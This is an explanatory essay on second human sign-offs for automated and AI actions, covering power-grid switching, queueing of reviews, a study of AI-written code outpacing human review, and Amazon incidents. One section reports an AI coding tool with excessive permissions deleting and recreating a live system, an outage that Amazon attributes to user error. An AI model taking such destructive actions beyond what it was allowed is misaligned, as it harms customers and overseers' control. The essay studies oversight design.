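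An action is reversible in practice only if someone can reverse it before the harm occurs. The operator can cancel the Wednesday outage at any moment until the crew removes the old insulators. After that, returning the line to service might take hours, but if the healthy line failed, the damaged one would trip soon after. There is therefore a strong case for a second signature on planned switching, because there is time to check it in advance but little time to correct it later. Singapore's framework would also place a checkpoint at this kind of step.

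### Signing the limits instead of the action

When nobody can approve each action, a second person can still approve the rules and limits within which the software acts. For a relay, these include the current at which it trips and the delay before it trips. One engineer calculates the settings, another recalculates them from the network data, and the relay may then work unattended for years.

The learned controller that charges and discharges a battery to protect the damaged line needs the same treatment. If it adjusts the battery once a minute, it makes 129,600 adjustments in 90 days under a single approval. A wrong limit would affect all of them, so the limit deserves a more careful check than any one adjustment. The reliability engineer should look up the 400 MW figure in the maintenance log, ask for test results showing that the flow can't rise by more than 20 MW a minute, and work out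 the 360 MW threshold himself.

His approval should also state what would cancel it. Suppose that one of the limits the controller relies on changes every 200 days on average. If the changes occur at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one limit will be out of date by the end of a 90-day approval, and a 3.4 per cent chance by the end of a seven-day one. Weekly approvals would take a lot of work, so it would be better to suspend the approval automatically after any new log entry until someone has looked at the entry.

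Limits can also determine which decisions reach a person. The company could let its software schedule an outage alone if no remaining line would exceed 80 per cent of its recorded limit after a further failure. The Wednesday request, at 96 per cent, would go to both signers. The database still lists the damaged line's limit as 500 MW, but 80 per cent of that is 400 MW, the line's true limit, so the margin would protect the line even if nobody noticed the outdated figure. However, people would have to review some sound requests that the software could have handled.

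### When the queue grows

A reviewer's workload, as a share of their time, is:

workload = recommendations per hour × minutes per review / 60

In this illustrative case, the operator takes four minutes to review a recommendation, and the engineer takes six because he also reads the log.

| Recommendations per hour | Operator reviews all | Engineer reviews all | Engineer reviews one in four |
|---|---|---|---|
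| 6 | 40% | 60% | 15% |
| 12 | 80% | 120% | 30% |
| 24 | 160% | 240% | 60% |

An operator working alone can keep up with 12 recommendations an hour. If each one also needs the engineer's signature, and the engineer finishes only 10 an hour, 16 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. The engineer could keep up by cutting each review from six minutes to five. At 24 recommendations an hour, he would have two and a half minutes for each. Reading the log would probably be the first step he skipped, because the signed form doesn't show whether he read it.

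Delays become long well before a reviewer is fully busy. Suppose an operator can review 15 requests an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, if 12 requests arrive an hour, each takes an average of 60 / (15 − 12) = 20 minutes, including the wait. If 14 arrive, the average rises to an hour. If a company plans to keep its reviewers busy all the time, requests will therefore queue or reviews will be rushed.

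At 12 recommendations an hour, a second engineer would bring the workload down to 60 per cent each. Sending a single engineer only one recommendation in four would reduce the workload further at no extra cost, provided the company can tell which recommendations matter.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

Software development provides measurements of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of doubling output per engineer within a year with the help of AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product. When an AI tool writes the code, the developer who submits it is roughly in the operator's position, and the colleague who reviews it is roughly in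 the engineer's.

The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, partly because of other changes at the company.

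The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Because there were also more pull requests, the number without human review rose roughly ninefold. Automated review spread from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, so this doesn't prove that people stopped checking, but it is what we would expect from the staffing calculation.

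The queue also grew. Among changes that received a substantive human review, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours before the surge, at least 114 at the peak, and still at least 73 in 2026. Delays across all changes fell mainly because more changes skipped such a review.

The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the days after an AI-written change. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues caution that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes. It sells customer-support software and can usually undo a bad change, unlike a control room that has just lost a line.

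Results from this one company may also not generalise, because it was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending and let developers choose when to adopt the tools. Estimates of the average effect of adoption on output range from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method, and the figures for review are simple trends, not estimates of what AI caused.

Still, reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers and found that 77.8 per cent had more changes to review after AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that AI-assisted changes received human review less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor,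 so it may reflect who submits the changes more than how reviewers treat them.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their cloud costs went down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes on its own. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and nobody else had to review its changes.

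Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

The two accounts of the December deletion can both be true. Excessive permissions may have allowed the tool to delete a live system, and the tool may then have chosen to do it. Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. If that review covers the permissions, it is a second signature on what a tool is allowed to do. A colleague could also stop a particular deletion if the review covers each use of those permissions.

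Amazon's retail website had its own failures in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both this report and Amazon's denial that it requires such approval. In its own statement, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

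Internal documents complicate Amazon's denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a draft prepared for a meeting about the failures named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. A senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to document changes to about 335 critical systems and get two reviews before deployment. Amazon's denial concerns new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, so it may be compatible with a rule that applies to every change to those systems.

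Amazon says the one incident that involved AI began when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The wiki resembles the outdated limit in the line-outage example. A senior engineer who knew how the system currently worked might have caught the mistake, but one who consulted the same wiki might not have. A rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered the change.

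There seem to be no published figures on whether any of these measures reduced outages. Comparing outages before and after would not settle the matter, because Amazon introduced the measures after an unusually bad period and would probably have had fewer failures anyway. The number of changes the second reviewers stopped, and their reasons, would be more informative. Amazon had also announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts in the preceding months, which could have left fewer people to review changes.

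### The case for fewer approvals

Opponents of further approvals can accept that unchecked software is dangerous and still argue that the money would be better spent on tests, operating limits and automatic stops. Tests run on every change and limits apply at all hours, without relying on anyone to stay alert. Automatic stops contain faults that nobody foresaw. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, adds that people struggle to control systems that work at machine speed, and that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than having none.

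Releasing updates in stages can prevent far more crashes than adding a second reviewer. Suppose a company issues 10 faulty updates a year and each would crash 1,000 computers. A second reviewer who catches half of the faulty updates leaves 5,000 crashes. If the company instead sends each update to 10 computers first and stops automatically when they crash, 100 computers crash. CrowdStrike's staged releases would probably help more than another signature on each file.

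Staged release works only for faults that show up early. In November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook email service was down for most of a day because of a faulty fix that had been running worldwide since July. According to Microsoft's first report, the fault appeared only under a certain kind of load (recounted in Woodruff, 2026, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*). Many physical decisions, such as opening a transmission line, also have no small-scale version to test first.

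The other reply is that someone has to choose the tests, limits and stops. If the team that wrote the software also decides what counts as a failure, the same mistaken assumption can end up in both the software and its checks, as happened with CrowdStrike's validator. Someone can also remove a useful check without anyone else noticing, as the supplier of the UK's flight-plan system did in 2021. These safeguards therefore need their own second signature, from a person with separate evidence, whenever the company introduces, weakens or removes them.

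Reviewing the rule that permits automated actions requires far fewer approvals than checking every action. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually let some code changes through with only an AI review and automatic approval. The rule that decides which changes qualify affects more code than any single pull request, so it deserves the closest review. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer examine.

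Opponents of a second signature have the better argument when actions are frequent and easy to reverse. Their argument is much weaker for the Wednesday outage, because the check takes minutes, the company has two days, and an automatic stop would act only after the regions had lost their connection.

### Emergencies

If the healthy line fails on Wednesday and the operator has to cut off some customers to save the other line, she shouldn't have to wait for the engineer. But an emergency rule that waives the second signature for every action would be too broad, because it would also let her take another line out of service unchecked. The override should cover only the actions that reduce the immediate danger. Enbridge was right to require a supervisor's permission for restarting its pumps but not for stopping them.

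The safer action isn't always obvious, because disconnecting customers can endanger some of them and disconnecting an overloaded line can overload neighbouring lines. The company can settle some of these questions in advance by having the engineer approve an emergency plan that lists which customers to cut off, in what order and at what flow. The operator then acts alone, following a plan that two people have checked.

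Some emergencies also leave time for a quick second opinion. North American reliability rules allow operators at most 30 minutes to bring the most critical flows back within their limits. A six-minute check fits into that time if the engineer is free, but not if he has a queue of 16 requests.

An override should take effect at once, alert another person and expire after a short period, so that the exception doesn't still apply days later. The operator can record a one-line reason at the time and explain it fully later. She also needs practice, because an operator who has never used the override may hesitate or use it badly. The Straits Times column notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then.

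Someone who took no part in the decision should review each override within a few days. The review comes too late to replace the missing signature, but it can still hold the operator to account. To reduce hindsight bias, the reviewer could look only at what was on the operator's screen and write down what he would have done, before learning the outcome.

The review should include overrides that did no harm, or staff may grow used to them, as Enbridge's staff grew used to exceeding the 10-minute limit. If the grid company's operators mark 40 of 400 monthly requests as urgent, some of the 40 may be ordinary jobs that would otherwise have waited too long for an engineer. In that case the company should hire a second engineer or send the current one fewer requests, since reprimanding the operators wouldn't shorten the queue.
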